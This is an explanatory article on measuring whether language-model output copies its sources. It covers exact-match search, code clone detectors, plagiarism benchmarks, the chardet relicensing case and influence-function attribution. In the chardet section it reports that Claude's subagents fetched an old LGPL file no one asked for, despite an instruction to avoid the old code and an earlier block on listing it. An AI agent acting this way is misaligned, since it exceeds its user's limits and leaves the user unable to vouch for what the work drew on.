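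*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) tested recent chat models by giving them the title and abstract of a real paper and having them write the rest. Some of the originals came from a large computational linguistics conference in 2019, so the models had probably trained on them. OpenAI's models, including GPT-6 Sol, did not reproduce the originals. The few long overlaps included a standard reference and a widely reported table of dataset statistics. However, this is one narrow task, and PROPME's developers caution that chat training could raise or lower the rate of copying.

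Deliberate extraction can also work on commercial models, not just open-weight ones such as Llama. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered long near-verbatim passages of books this way, though not for every book they tried.

### How long and how rare a match should be

Short matches are nearly unavoidable. PROPME removed every prompt that occurred whole in the training data, but pieces of the remaining sentences still matched it, with matches averaging 6.5 to 8 tokens and reaching 49 at most. Removing whole-sentence matches with Dolma 3 eliminated 826 of 2,000 everyday English sentences.

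Aerni and colleagues used a 50-character minimum, which is roughly a quarter to a third as long as 50 tokens. At that length, matches include GPT-4o's "frequency of the microwaves matches the natural f", which appears on only a handful of web pages, as well as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", which anyone might write. Their 7% to 15% figure includes both kinds of match.

A longer limit misses more copies and raises fewer false alarms, but Cooper and colleagues found that it can also reveal more memorization. They scored Wikipedia passages by the probability OLMo 2 32B assigned them, and set a threshold that only about 0.1% of unseen passages would pass. For ten-token endings, the share of training passages that passed was 1.06 percentage points above that level. For 50-token endings, it was 2.64 points above. Because the model can guess so many short endings, the threshold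 for them has to be very high, and a lot of real memorization falls below it.

However, a 50-token limit on exact matches is strict. The ferryman copy changes a few words and punctuation marks, so its longest match is 12 tokens. A limerick or a one-line joke may be shorter than 50 tokens. Aerni and colleagues' limit would catch the ferryman's 12-token span, but it would also flag all those stock phrases.

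Filtering by rarity removes many stock phrases but introduces other errors. Each word is scored separately, so "To be, or not to be" seems unremarkable, while a long chemical name or a postal address seems distinctive even though nobody composed it. The score also isn't the probability of a coincidence, because words aren't independent. Liu, Min and colleagues searched for strings from human-written documents in a corpus from which they had removed overlapping documents. Once the preceding 15 or more tokens matched, the corpus predicted the next token correctly more than 75% of the time. A match that has reached 15 tokens is therefore likely to continue, whether a person or a model wrote the text.

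Neither setting accounts for quotations or passages copied from a common source, so a match is stronger evidence about the wording than about its author. A long, rare match may be a sentence from a speech that hundreds of news sites reported, in which case the speaker should get the credit. In Common Pile, the opening of a typical long match occurred between 10 and 149 times, depending on the model and prompt. OLMoTrace shows at most ten randomly chosen passages per span, so the original may not be among them. Sorting the copies by date helps, but a web crawl may have collected an old page only recently.

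### When the training data are closed

Most commercial developers don't release their training data, so outsiders have to search a substitute. Aerni and colleagues used a 10-terabyte snapshot of the public web that ended in March 2022. They treat their results as a lower bound because the models also trained on newer pages and perhaps on private text. That is reasonable for the total amount of matching text, but any single match could be with a page that the developer had filtered out of the training data. Searching the live web is easier and covers newer text, but a matching page may be more recent than the output, or someone may have written it with the same model. A match counts as a possible source only if the text was public before the model's training cutoff.

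Some vendors run their own matching tools. GitHub checks suggestions from its coding assistant, Copilot, against an index of all public repositories on its site, using about 150 characters of the suggestion and the code around it. Customers can choose to block matching suggestions or to see them with links to the matching files and any licences found. According to GitHub, the system has 10 to 20 milliseconds to search billions of files. Typically less than 1% of suggestions match. For suggestions that appear as the programmer types, Copilot provides references only if the programmer accepts the suggestion, and it doesn't check suggestions the programmer has altered. In February 2026, GitHub extended the feature to an agent that works unattended (*Copilot coding agent supports code referencing*, 2026). The agent can't block matches and only records them in a log, which someone has to read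 to find them.

Here too, matching files may share an earlier source, which makes it hard to identify the original. In GitHub's own example, Copilot completes FizzBuzz, a beginner's exercise that prints numbers and replaces some of them with words. The log lists two matching files, but neither programmer is likely to have invented the solution. One file is under the GPL-3.0 licence, which sets conditions on reuse, and no licence was found for the other.

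Microsoft sells similar checks for other companies' models, including one for song lyrics, articles and recipes. Google's *How Gemini Code Assist works* describes citations that appear when its coding assistant quotes at length from an existing source. These notices are useful to programmers, but they don't show that a model can report its own sources. Copilot's notices come from a separate program that compares the finished text with an index, and it would give the same result if a person had typed the code. Because the index isn't the training data, a match shows that the output resembles indexed code but doesn't show that the model was trained on that code.

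What a failed search is worth depends on how many copies it would have caught. Suppose that a share *π* of outputs are copies, that the search catches a share *c* of them, and that it never flags an original. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the output is a copy is

*π*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *πc*)

If 2% of outputs are copies and the search catches 90% of them, finding no match lowers the chance that an output is a copy to 0.2%. If the search catches 30%, the chance is still 1.4%. Searching the full training data with an exact index catches nearly all long verbatim copies, so finding no match practically rules them out. The same search catches almost no reworded copies.

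Copilot's index leaves out private repositories and code hosted outside GitHub, and it can miss recent code because GitHub refreshes it only every few months. Microsoft warns that its own service's code index stops at April 6, 2023. For anything published on GitHub since then, that service's *c* is zero, so finding no match does not change the chance of copying.

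## Measuring reworded copies with clone detection

An exact search can miss a copied function if someone renames its variables, because each new name breaks the match. This problem predates language models. Teachers look for plagiarized homework, and companies look for duplicated code so that they don't have to fix the same bug in several places. Their tools ignore some differences between two programs and measure the rest.

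### Four types of clone

Software engineers call matching pieces of code clones and sort them into four types, which *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* (2026) defines. A short invented function can illustrate them. It adds up library fines, charging $2 a day for every book that is more than a week late:

```python
def total_fine(days_late):
    total = 0
    for days in days_late:
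        if days > 7:
            total = total + days * 2
    return total
```

A Type 1 clone differs only in layout and comments:

```python
def total_fine(days_late):
    total = 0  # in dollars
    for days in days_late:
        if days > 7: total = total + days * 2
    return total
```

A Type 2 clone can also have different names, data types or fixed values:

```python
def add_up(xs):
    s = 0
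    for x in xs:
        if x > 7:
            s = s + x * 2
    return s
```

In a Type 3 clone, someone has added, removed or edited statements. This one caps the total at $100:

```python
def add_up(xs):
    s = 0
    for x in xs:
        if x > 7:
            s = s + x * 2
    if s > 100:
        s = 100
    return s
```

A Type 4 clone does the same job with different code:

```python
def total_fine(days_late):
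    return 2 * sum(d for d in days_late if d > 7)
```

*Bidirectional Code Reuse in Software Redesign* (2026) points out that Type 3 clones don't have to do the same thing. The capped function returns a different result once the fines pass $100.

Clones resemble each other, but neither has to be a copy of the other. A long Type 1 clone is nearly always a copy, whereas many Python programmers would write the one-line version without having seen the other version. As the changes get bigger, copies become harder to detect and a match becomes weaker evidence of copying.

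### What each detector compares

The table shows roughly which clones each kind of detector finds.

| Detector | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Type 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact string search | In pieces | In pieces | In pieces | Rarely |
| Token tiling (JPlag) | Yes | Yes | Long unchanged stretches | Rarely |
| Winnowing (MOSS, Copydetect) | Yes | Yes, if it ignores names | Long unchanged stretches | Rarely |
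| Syntax trees | Yes | Yes | Usually | Rarely |
| Learned embeddings | Yes | Usually | Usually | Sometimes, with false alarms |

Prechelt, Malpohl and Philippsen built JPlag for programming courses and describe it in *Finding Plagiarisms among a Set of Programs with JPlag*. It discards comments, spacing and names, and turns what remains into a string of tokens that record the program's structure. In a simplified version of this scheme, the original fine calculator becomes nine tokens:

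BEGIN_FUNCTION, ASSIGN, BEGIN_LOOP, BEGIN_IF, ASSIGN, END_IF, END_LOOP, RETURN, END_FUNCTION

The Type 1 and Type 2 clones produce the same string. The Type 3 clone has three extra tokens before RETURN, for the cap.

JPlag compares two strings by greedy string tiling. It finds the longest run of tokens that they share, marks it as a tile, and repeats this on the unmarked tokens until no shared run reaches a minimum length. The similarity of programs *A* and *B* is then

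similarity = 2 × (tokens in tiles) / (length of *A* + length of *B*)

The original and its Type 3 clone share a run of seven tokens at the start and a run of two at the end. With a minimum match length of three tokens, only the first run counts, and the similarity is 2 × 7 / (9 + 12), or 67%. The similarity rises to 86% with a minimum of two and falls to zero with a minimum of nine, the setting that JPlag's developers used. The Type 4 clone becomes BEGIN_FUNCTION, RETURN, CALL, END_FUNCTION, which shares no two consecutive tokens with the original.

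In its developers' tests, JPlag caught over 90% of 77 plagiarized programs. Many came from volunteers whom the developers had asked to disguise a program as a cheating student might. Most of the volunteers spent between 7 and 40 minutes on this, and a language model can rewrite a program much more thoroughly in that time.

MOSS, another plagiarism checker, uses a faster method called winnowing, which Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken introduced in *Winnowing* in 2003. Their example is the lyric "A do run run run, a do run run". The program removes spaces, capitals and punctuation, takes every run of five characters (adoru, dorun, orunr and so on), and converts each into a number, its hash. The same five characters always give the same hash. The first dozen hashes in the example are 77, 74, 42, 17, 98, 50, 17, 98, 8, 88, 67 and 39. The program then slides a window of four along the row and keeps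 the smallest hash in each window, or the rightmost one if there is a tie:

| Window | Smallest hash | Its place in the row |
|---|---|---|
| 77, 74, 42, 17 | 17 | 4th |
| 74, 42, 17, 98 | 17 | 4th |
| 42, 17, 98, 50 | 17 | 4th |
| 17, 98, 50, 17 | 17 | 7th |
| 98, 50, 17, 98 | 17 | 7th |
| 50, 17, 98, 8 | 8 | 9th |
| 17, 98, 8, 88 | 8 | 9th |
| 98, 8, 88, 67 | 8 | 9th |
| 8, 88, 67, 39 | 8 | 9th |

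Neighbouring windows usually have the same minimum, so the nine windows produce only three fingerprints: the 17 at position 4, the 17 at position 7 and the 8 at position 9.

Suppose another text contains "orunrunr". Its eight characters give the hashes 42, 17, 98 and 50, which fill one window, so the program keeps the 17 in both texts whatever surrounds it. In general, two texts that share at least *w* + *k* − 1 consecutive characters must share a fingerprint, where *w* is the window size and *k* is the number of characters per hash. Here that is 4 + 5 − 1 = 8 characters. Simpler ways of choosing hashes don't guarantee this. Keeping every fourth hash fails if someone adds one character at the start, because all the positions shift. When Schleimer and colleagues tried keeping only hashes that are multiples of 50 on 500,000 web pages, one stretch of nearly 30,000 characters had no fingerprint.

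Other detectors compare syntax trees, which record how the parts of a program are nested. In the Type 3 clone, the loop and everything inside it form one branch and the cap is on another, so a tree detector can match the whole loop regardless of what is inserted beside it. It can match much less of the Type 4 clone, which calls `sum` where the original has a loop and several assignments.

Learned embeddings are the main hope for detecting Type 4 clones. A neural network turns each piece of code into a list of numbers, and the detector counts two pieces as clones if their lists are similar enough. A similarity threshold that works for one embedding model may not work for another. *Identifying and Characterizing Semantic Clones of Solidity Functions* (2026) had ChatGPT summarize functions from blockchain programs, then compared embeddings of the summaries from three models, using a threshold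 of 0.8 for each. One model found 31% of the true clones and correctly rejected 84% of the other pairs. A second found 85% and rejected 28%. The third, CodeBERT, found 93% but rejected none of the other pairs, so its results were useless.

A tester can also run both programs. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a tool called HyClone, which combines a language model's judgement with a comparison of the two programs' outputs on generated inputs. Different outputs prove that the programs aren't equivalent, but programs that match on every tested input may still differ on others. For example, the capped and uncapped fine calculators both return 60 for two books that are 10 and 20 days late.

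### How much generated code matches

In *On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code Generated by ChatGPT*, Colombo, Mariani and colleagues (2025) used JPlag to look for copyleft code in ChatGPT's output. (Copyleft licences typically require people who reuse code to release the result under the same licence.) They took 7,347 Java methods, each at least ten lines long, from 146 popular repositories. They gave GPT-4 Turbo each method's description and signature (its name, inputs and output type) and asked for the code five times. They got usable answers for 6,917 methods.

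JPlag detected no similarity to the original in any answer for 82.67% of these methods. The mean similarity of the five answers was above 0.70 for 102 methods (1.48%), and the maximum was above 0.70 for 232 (3.35%). The maximum shows whether any of the five tries produced a close match, and the mean is closer to what a programmer who asks once should expect.

The researchers chose a threshold of 0.70 because a copy should have a lot in common with its source. They then checked this choice by reading a selection of answers with scores from 0.45 to 0.95. Most of those above 0.70 looked suspicious, and only a few below it did. The totals depend heavily on the threshold. At 0.90, only 30 methods would qualify by their mean score and 96 by their maximum.

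A high score doesn't identify the source. In one of the study's examples, ChatGPT's answer scored 1.0 and printed the same message as the original method, "Too chaotic", which wasn't in the prompt. But the method solves a popular exercise from the website HackerRank that requires this message, and many people have posted solutions. The study also compared each answer only with the method it was meant to reproduce, so it would have missed code copied from anywhere else.

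When the prompt also included the rest of the class (the group of methods that the missing one belonged to), the share of methods above 0.70 rose to 9.73% by mean and 19.50% by maximum. The increase may come from memorization, since longer prompts draw out more memorized text, or from the surrounding code leaving fewer ways to write the missing method. Repeating the test on classes published after the model's training cutoff would help separate the two explanations.

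JPlag compares programs in pairs, which is too slow for finding an unknown source among billions of files. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2026) combines two faster detectors. An embedding model called SourceTracker picks the 100 most similar files, and winnowing then ranks them. To test the combination, the researchers cut fragments from files in an open code collection, randomly renamed some recurring words in about half of them, and searched for each fragment's source among 100,000 files. Each search scored 100% if the source ranked first, 50% if second, 33% if third and so on, and the average of these scores is called the mean reciprocal rank.

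| Method | 7 tokens | 30 tokens | 60 tokens | 480 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings alone | 5.5% | 53.8% | 81.2% | 98.8% |
| Winnowing alone | 20.4% | 68.3% | 84.2% | 97.8% |
| Both | 10.5% | 68.9% | 89.6% | 99.3% |
| OLMoTrace, on renamed code | 26.1% | 39.2% | 44.3% | 67.3% |

On 60-token fragments, roughly the length of a small function, the combined method scored twice as high as OLMoTrace, the exact-match tool, because each renamed word splits OLMoTrace's match into shorter pieces that occur in many files. OLMoTrace had the harder test because it was given only renamed fragments. That probably explains little of the gap, since raising the chance of renaming each eligible word from 10% to 60% lowered the combined method's score by only four percentage points.

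The tests used fragments of existing files, not code written by a model, and a model may change more than names. Every fragment had a source in the collection, so the scores don't show how often the tool would wrongly match original code to a file. Gurioli and colleagues deliberately left out Types 3 and 4 because code that has changed that much may draw on many sources at once, leaving no single right answer to score against.

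If the training data are closed, the remaining option is to search the web. Bifolco, Annicchiarico and colleagues (2025) built *CodeGenLink*, a GitHub Copilot extension that has a language model look for web pages related to a piece of generated code. It extracts the code from those pages, discards weak matches, and tries to find the licence of the rest. In a test on 201 programming tasks, with a clone detector as the filter, 88% to 90% of the links shown were relevant at a threshold of 0.5, and all were relevant at 0.8.

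However, the searches rarely found a close match. For the 100 tasks from one benchmark, they returned 263 links. The researchers judged only 14 of these highly relevant, and those 14 covered 11 pieces of code. Nobody knows how many of the other pieces had a source that the search missed, because there is no collection of generated code with known sources to check against.

*More Code, Less Reuse* (2026), a study of changes that AI agents propose to software projects, reports that language models rarely produce identical code and tend to produce Type 4 clones, which existing tools often miss. This is another reason to treat low counts with caution.

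### Reworded prose

Changing the names in a program usually leaves its structure intact, but rewording a paragraph can change every word and the order of the sentences. An earlier detector reviewed by Gurioli and colleagues correctly classified all the verbatim plagiarism in its test set, 88% of the paraphrases and 62% of the borrowed ideas.

*Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition on this problem held by PAN, a workshop series on text forensics. The organizers had four language models merge groups of two to four related scientific papers into fake new ones. Each model combined two papers, then added any others one at a time. The six teams that entered received 200 of the fakes and had to find all their sources among 100,000 articles.

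The best system, from a team called JLP, used each sentence as a separate query and combined keyword search with embeddings. It scored 0.799 out of 1 on the main measure, which is higher when the most heavily used sources rank near the top. Its top ten results included 85.4% of the sources on average. A plain keyword search with the whole document (BM25, which OLMoTrace also uses for ranking) scored 0.553 and found 57.7%. Embeddings of whole documents did worse, at 0.391 and 44.5%. Technical terms tend to survive a paraphrase, which helps keyword search with physics and computer science papers. Keyword search wouldn't help with the ferryman story, because the paraphrase about the toll bridge shares only words like "the", "he" and "one" with the original.

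Merging made some sources harder to find. When a fake combined three sources, most systems often found the last one but missed the first two, whose content the model had rewritten twice. JLP's sentence-by-sentence search largely avoided this problem. Some sources left no apparent trace in the fake. In one case, the model received papers on turning stories into video and on image recognition but wrote about digital tools for mental health, and no system found either source.

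Fakes like that one are rare in the main test set because the organizers used other language models to select papers with recoverable traces of their sources. For a second set, they gave one model three source papers in a single prompt and did not filter the results. The plain keyword search's mean reciprocal rank, which depends on how high the first correct source appears, fell from 0.832 on the main set to 0.570 on the second. JLP had not submitted code that the organizers could run on the second set. Greiner-Petter and colleagues aren't sure that all the fakes in this set still contain enough of their sources to count as plagiarism.

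*Overview of PAN 2026* (Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to also include genuine papers and fakes that expand one source paragraph into several. The published results cover neither, so they don't show how often a system would wrongly flag an honest author's work. Expansion would probably be hard to detect too, because it leaves only a little of the source in any one place.

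### The chardet rewrite

In March 2026, Dan Blanchard released version 7.0 of chardet, a Python library that detects which character encoding a file uses. Mark Pilgrim had created chardet in 2006 by porting code from Mozilla, and Blanchard had maintained it since 2012. Its licence, the LGPL, requires modified versions to use the same terms, and this had kept chardet out of Python's standard library. For version 7.0, Blanchard had Claude write a replacement in five days and released it under the MIT licence, which has very few conditions. He later published the transcripts, with a log of every time Claude had accessed the old code.

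Without source code or web access, Claude could describe much of chardet's old design. It explained how chardet runs a set of "probers", each of which tests for one encoding or family of encodings, and how their state machines reject impossible byte sequences. But it left out several probers, got a confidence formula wrong, and invented the names ME_ONE, ME_TWO and ME_THREE for states that are only numbers in the real code. Blanchard concludes that Claude knew the architecture thoroughly but did not have a reliable copy of the source. His conclusion about the source is less certain, because Claude was describing the design, not trying to recite the code, and memorized text may come out only once in many attempts.

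For the rewrite, Blanchard started from an empty repository and told Claude not to look at the old code or use any code under the LGPL or the stricter GPL. This instruction can't remove what a model has already learned. Colombo and colleagues told ChatGPT not to copy any known implementation, and concluded that it showed no awareness of producing licensed code.

The instruction also did not keep old files out of Claude's context. On the first day, February 25, Blanchard blocked a subagent (a helper that Claude starts for part of a task) from listing the old repository. The same day, he told Claude to consult three old files that he had largely written himself, to reuse facts such as which languages use which encodings. The next day, Claude read another file to check how to call the old versions for a speed comparison. On February 27, after Claude had finished the new detection engine and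 was working on compatibility with older versions, subagents fetched all of `universaldetector.py`, which coordinates the old probers, although nobody had asked them to. Git, the version-control system, attributes 510 of that file's 567 lines to Blanchard and 32 to Pilgrim.

When Pilgrim first objected to the new licence, Blanchard replied that the work had begun with no access to the old source tree. Willison (2026) quoted the reply in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a "clean room" implementation* and noticed, before the full log came out, that the project's plan showed Claude consulting one of the old files. A similarity score could not have revealed such access, because reading a file doesn't necessarily leave a trace in the output.

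Blanchard then compared the versions with JPlag and with Copydetect, an open-source tool based on winnowing:

| Versions | JPlag average | JPlag maximum | Copydetect average | Copydetect maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1.0 and 5.2.0 | 99.08% | 99.11% | 93.75% | 100% |
| 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 | 3.30% | 80.05% | 67.35% | 100% |
| 6.0.0 and 7.0.0 | 0.04% | 1.30% | 3.30% | 59.21% |

JPlag versions 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 have the same detection code, but their average similarity in JPlag is only 3.30%. The average is low because it divides the matching tokens by the size of both programs, and version 6.0.0 is far bigger, with some 280,000 lines of automatically generated language data. JPlag's maximum similarity, which was 80.05% for these versions, is the share of one program that matches the other, taking whichever program has the higher share. JPlag's help page *Match ranking* recommends the maximum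 for programs of very different sizes.

The 0.04% for version 7.0.0 has the same problem. JPlag found 47 matching tokens. Since the maximum is 1.30%, version 7.0.0 has about 3,600 tokens, and since the average is 0.04%, the two versions together have about 235,000. Even if Claude had copied every token of version 7.0.0 from version 6.0.0, the average would have been only about 3%, so the 1.30% is the informative figure.

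Copydetect's maximum, by contrast, overstates copying. It is the highest score for any single file, and the 59.21% comes from a three-line file that starts the program from the command line. Nearly every Python package with a command-line tool has a similar file.

JPlag found three matches, few enough to read individually rather than rely on percentages. The first is 18 tokens of import statements, which load different things in the two versions. The second is 15 tokens that set up command-line options. The third pairs 14 tokens from a list of language codes with an unrelated series of variables set to False.

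Copydetect also found a 10% match between `universaldetector.py` and its replacement. Both count null bytes to recognize certain encodings, and both contain a table that pairs encodings, such as ASCII with Windows-1252. Blanchard says that anyone writing such a library would arrive at these independently. That is plausible for the null bytes, but the table appears to be the one that the subagents had extracted from the old file, which would make it context copying. This probably doesn't matter for the licence, because the table is a short list of facts from a file that Blanchard mostly wrote. But it shows that code can look generic and still have a particular source.

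### What the scores can settle

Pilgrim argued that calling the new version a complete rewrite was irrelevant, because the people behind it had seen plenty of the original code, and that using a code generator gave them no additional rights. In a clean-room rewrite, one team studies the original and writes a specification, and a second team that has never seen the original writes the new code. Blanchard accepts that he didn't do this, but replies that a clean room is only a way to make sure the result isn't a derivative work, and that one can check the result directly.

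Richard Fontana, who co-wrote the LGPL's third version, largely sided with Blanchard. In a comment that Willison quotes, he saw no basis for concluding that version 7.0.0 had to be under the LGPL, because nobody had identified any copyrightable expression that survived from earlier versions. He also said he probably wouldn't have chosen the MIT licence himself. Fontana seems right on the published evidence, though no court has yet ruled on a rewrite like this.

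The low maximum makes it very unlikely that version 7.0.0 contains long passages of version 6.0.0, verbatim or with names changed. Edited copies would also have shown up if they kept long enough stretches of the original structure. Blanchard reports that Git attributes no lines of the new version to Pilgrim, even with its most aggressive search for copied code. This result adds little evidence, because Git matches text and attributes a reworded line to whoever committed it.

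JPlag can miss Type 4 clones. If Claude had rewritten each function in the old library in a different style, JPlag could still have reported a score near zero. Corbet (2026) gives a more extreme example in *The relicensing of chardet*. A translation of chardet into the programming language Lisp would have very little similarity to the original, but most people would agree that it was derived from it. For the same reason, training a model to get low JPlag scores might only teach it to disguise its copying better.

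A clone detector can't rule out a copied design either, so someone has to compare the designs, as Blanchard did in detail. The old versions run dozens of probers side by side, each keeping its own running confidence score, while the new one passes the data through 12 stages in sequence to eliminate candidates. The scoring methods differ too. These differences are better evidence that Claude didn't copy the overall design than the percentages are, although Blanchard has an interest in the answer. Blanchard adds that the encoding detectors from Google, IBM and Firefox use similar basic techniques, so these are common solutions to the problem. IBM's is a weak example because it drew on the same Mozilla research paper as chardet.

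None of this settles whether version 7.0.0 derives from the old code through Claude's training. The old library could have influenced what Claude wrote without leaving recognizable code in it, for example by teaching Claude which approaches to avoid. Testing for that would require either retraining Claude without chardet or estimating how much the old files contributed to the output.

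## Estimating which training documents caused an output

To test whether a suspected source caused an output, researchers can remove the source from the training data, train the model again, and see whether the output changes. They call this leave-one-out retraining. Retraining Claude without chardet would be the direct test of whether chardet 7.0.0 derives from the old code.

Measuring a document's effect by retraining the model without it takes at least one training run per document. It usually takes many more, because two models trained on identical data will differ if they start from different random weights or read the data in a different order. *LoRIF* (2026) describes an experiment that measured the effect of removing each of 50 text sequences from a training set of just 1,024. The experiment used 50 random seeds to average out chance differences. Each seed required one model trained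 on everything and 50 models each trained with a different sequence removed, for a total of 2,550 training runs.

*Learned, Then Lost* (Speck and Shepard, 2026) reports a similar measurement with larger models. Speck and Shepard trained 32 copies of GPT-2, each with 124 million weights, on 2.5 billion tokens of web text. Early in training, some models received a single 194-token passage about an invented person, Gizmo Harrington. Others received a passage of the same length about Jimmie Nicol, whose name occurs four times in the training data. Fifty steps later, in all eight seeds, each group predicted its own passage slightly better than the other group did. By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect this advantage.

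That is good evidence of forgetting for Gizmo Harrington, since the final test could have detected an effect about two-thirds the size of the original, but weak evidence for Jimmie Nicol, where only an effect nearly twice the original size would have been detectable. The weights still differed from those of a model trained without the passage, by 44% of the distance between two models trained with different seeds. A document can therefore have a lasting effect on a model's weights without measurably helping the model predict that document.

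### The influence function

An influence function estimates the effect of retraining using only the finished model and its training data. The idea comes from statistics in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang adapted it to neural networks in 2017. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, give this version for removing one training example, *z*:

change in *f* ≈ (1/*N*) · ∇*f*(*θ*)<sup>T</sup> · *H*<sup>−1</sup> · ∇*ℓ*(*z*, *θ*)

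- *θ* is the model's weights, and *N* is the number of training examples.
- ∇*ℓ*(*z*, *θ*) is the gradient of the model's loss (its prediction error) on *z*. It points in the direction that would make the model worse at *z* fastest. Training on *z* pushes the weights the other way, so without *z* they would drift in this direction.
- *H* is the Hessian, a table of how sharply the average training loss curves in every direction. Multiplying by its inverse turns the missing push into a shift of the weights, which is small where the other examples hold the weights firmly in place and large where they don't.
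- *f* is whatever the researcher wants to explain, and ∇*f*(*θ*)<sup>T</sup> converts the shift of the weights into a change in *f*.

For a language model, *f* is usually the loss on the output in question. A positive result then predicts that removing *z* would make that output less likely.

The numbers 1, 1, 1 and 5 make a small example. Suppose a model has a single weight, *θ*, and its loss on each number *z* is ½(*θ* − *z*)². Training minimizes the average loss, which sets *θ* to the mean, 2. To estimate what happens to the mean without the 5, let *f* be *θ* itself, so that its gradient is 1. The curvature is also 1, and the gradient of the loss on the 5 is 2 − 5 = −3. The estimated change is

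(1/4) × 1 × 1 × (−3) = −0.75

The mean of the other three numbers is 1, so the true change is −1. The estimate falls short because it is based on how fast the mean moves when the 5 loses a little weight, and is calculated as if that rate stayed constant until the 5 is gone. The mean moves faster as the other numbers gain a larger share of the weight. For a mean, this error nearly disappears in a large dataset, because the estimate is always (*N* − 1)/*N* of the true change.

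The formula has worse problems when applied to language models. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) explains that it requires a model that has reached a true minimum of its loss, with the loss curving upward in every direction. Developers rarely train models that far, and a neural network's loss typically has directions that are flat or curve downward. Standard methods can make the Hessian invertible anyway, but earlier work found that they move the estimate away from the leave-one-out effect.

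### Shrinking the Hessian

The Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights, so a model with 8 billion weights has a Hessian with 64 quintillion entries, which is too large to store or invert. The simplest shortcut is to leave out the Hessian and measure only how closely the gradients of the training document and the output align.

K-FAC keeps more of the curvature. It treats each layer separately and builds that layer's part of the Hessian from two much smaller tables, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, that part of the Hessian would have about 280 trillion entries if stored in full, while the two smaller tables have about 34 million in total. EK-FAC also corrects K-FAC's estimate of how strong the curvature is along each direction, which takes another pass over the training data.

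Low-rank projection shrinks the gradients by multiplying them by random matrices. This turns each gradient into a much shorter list of numbers while roughly preserving how closely any two gradients align. In speed tests in *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the projection kept 4,096 numbers (64 × 64) per layer. Without it, the layer in the example above would need 16.8 million. Another method, TrackStar, estimates the curvature from gradients it has already compressed.

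Grosse and colleagues first applied influence functions to large language models in 2023, using EK-FAC. They found that many of the high scores came from surface features such as shared wording, although larger models seemed to rely on more abstract similarities. Later researchers have mostly tried to reduce the computation the estimates require, and several groups have only recently checked in detail what a high score means.

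### Following the training run

Trajectory methods use the record of how the model was trained instead of relying on the finished weights alone. If the model trained on *z* at step *s* and finished at step *T*, the basic formula in Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, is

change in *f* ≈ *η*<sub>s</sub> · ∇*f*(*θ*<sub>T</sub>)<sup>T</sup> · [(*I* − *η*<sub>T−1</sub>*H*<sub>T−1</sub>) ⋯ (*I* − *η*<sub>s+1</sub>*H*<sub>s+1</sub>)] · ∇*ℓ*(*z*, *θ*<sub>s</sub>)

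Here *η* is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves a shift unchanged. The last factor is the shift that *z* caused in the weights at step *s*, and each bracketed factor describes how one later update changed that shift. If the learning rate times the curvature is 0.1 in some direction, each later step leaves 90% of the shift in that direction, and about 0.5% remains after 50 steps. This is one way a model can forget a passage it has learned.

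The formula needs saved copies of the weights and a log of when the model trained on each document, but it doesn't need an inverse Hessian or a model that has reached a minimum. It also estimates a slightly different effect, that of skipping *z* at one particular step.

The accuracy of these estimates depends heavily on details of training such as the optimizer and the learning rate. Most trajectory methods assume plain gradient descent, but most developers use an optimizer called AdamW, whose updates also depend on gradients from earlier steps. Deng and colleagues derived a version for AdamW and compared the estimates from both versions with the effects measured by retraining. On GPT-2, at the highest learning rate tested, the rank correlation between estimated and true effects was 0.37 with the gradient descent version and 0.73 with the AdamW version. (A rank correlation is 1 if two lists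 have the same order and about 0 if their orders are unrelated.) On Llama 3.2 1B, it rose from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest learning rate and from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest. The approximation gets worse as updates get larger and as more of them follow the step that used the document.

### Three copies of one passage

Suppose a passage occurs three times in the training data and any one copy is enough for the model to recite it. Leave-one-out retraining would show that each copy has no effect, because the other two remain. These three effects add up to zero, but removing all three copies ends the recitation. Even perfect retraining would give these results, so they aren't caused by approximation.

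Influence functions have the same problem, because the standard estimate for a group of documents is the sum of the estimates for its members. Heo and colleagues add a term for each pair of documents that depends on whether they shift the model in similar ways. For *k* identical copies, the standard estimate grows in proportion to *k* and the extra term in proportion to *k*². On six combinations of datasets and small models, the corrected estimate matched the results of removing groups and retraining much better than the sum did. The correction probably wouldn't fix the estimate in the three-copy example, though. If a model recites a passage with near certainty, its loss on that passage is almost flat around the current weights, so neither term predicts the effect of removing the last copy.

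It is safer to remove a work together with all its copies, but finding them all is hard. Deleting only the exact copies wasn't enough in the experiment by Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) reports a related failure in tests of whether one exact record was in the training data. The researchers deleted near-duplicates with an overlap score of at least 0.8 and fine-tuned the model again. The tests' false alarm rate was still 66% to 71%, at a setting meant to give 5%, because looser duplicates remained.

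A provenance report should therefore usually name the work rather than a particular web page or file. "This is the opening of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*" can be true even if no single copy of the novel in the training data made a difference to the output.

### Two kinds of test

Researchers check attribution methods either by retraining or by planting sources in the training data and trying to find them. The usual score for retraining tests is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). To compute it, researchers remove random subsets of the training data, retrain the model without each subset, and measure how the loss on some output changes. They predict each change by adding the attribution scores of the removed documents. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and measured changes.

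For example, suppose a method predicts that removing subsets A, B, C and D will raise the loss by 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and that the real increases are 0.9, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.1. The method ranks A and D correctly but swaps B and C. Since the LDS depends only on the order of the changes and not their sizes, it is 0.8.

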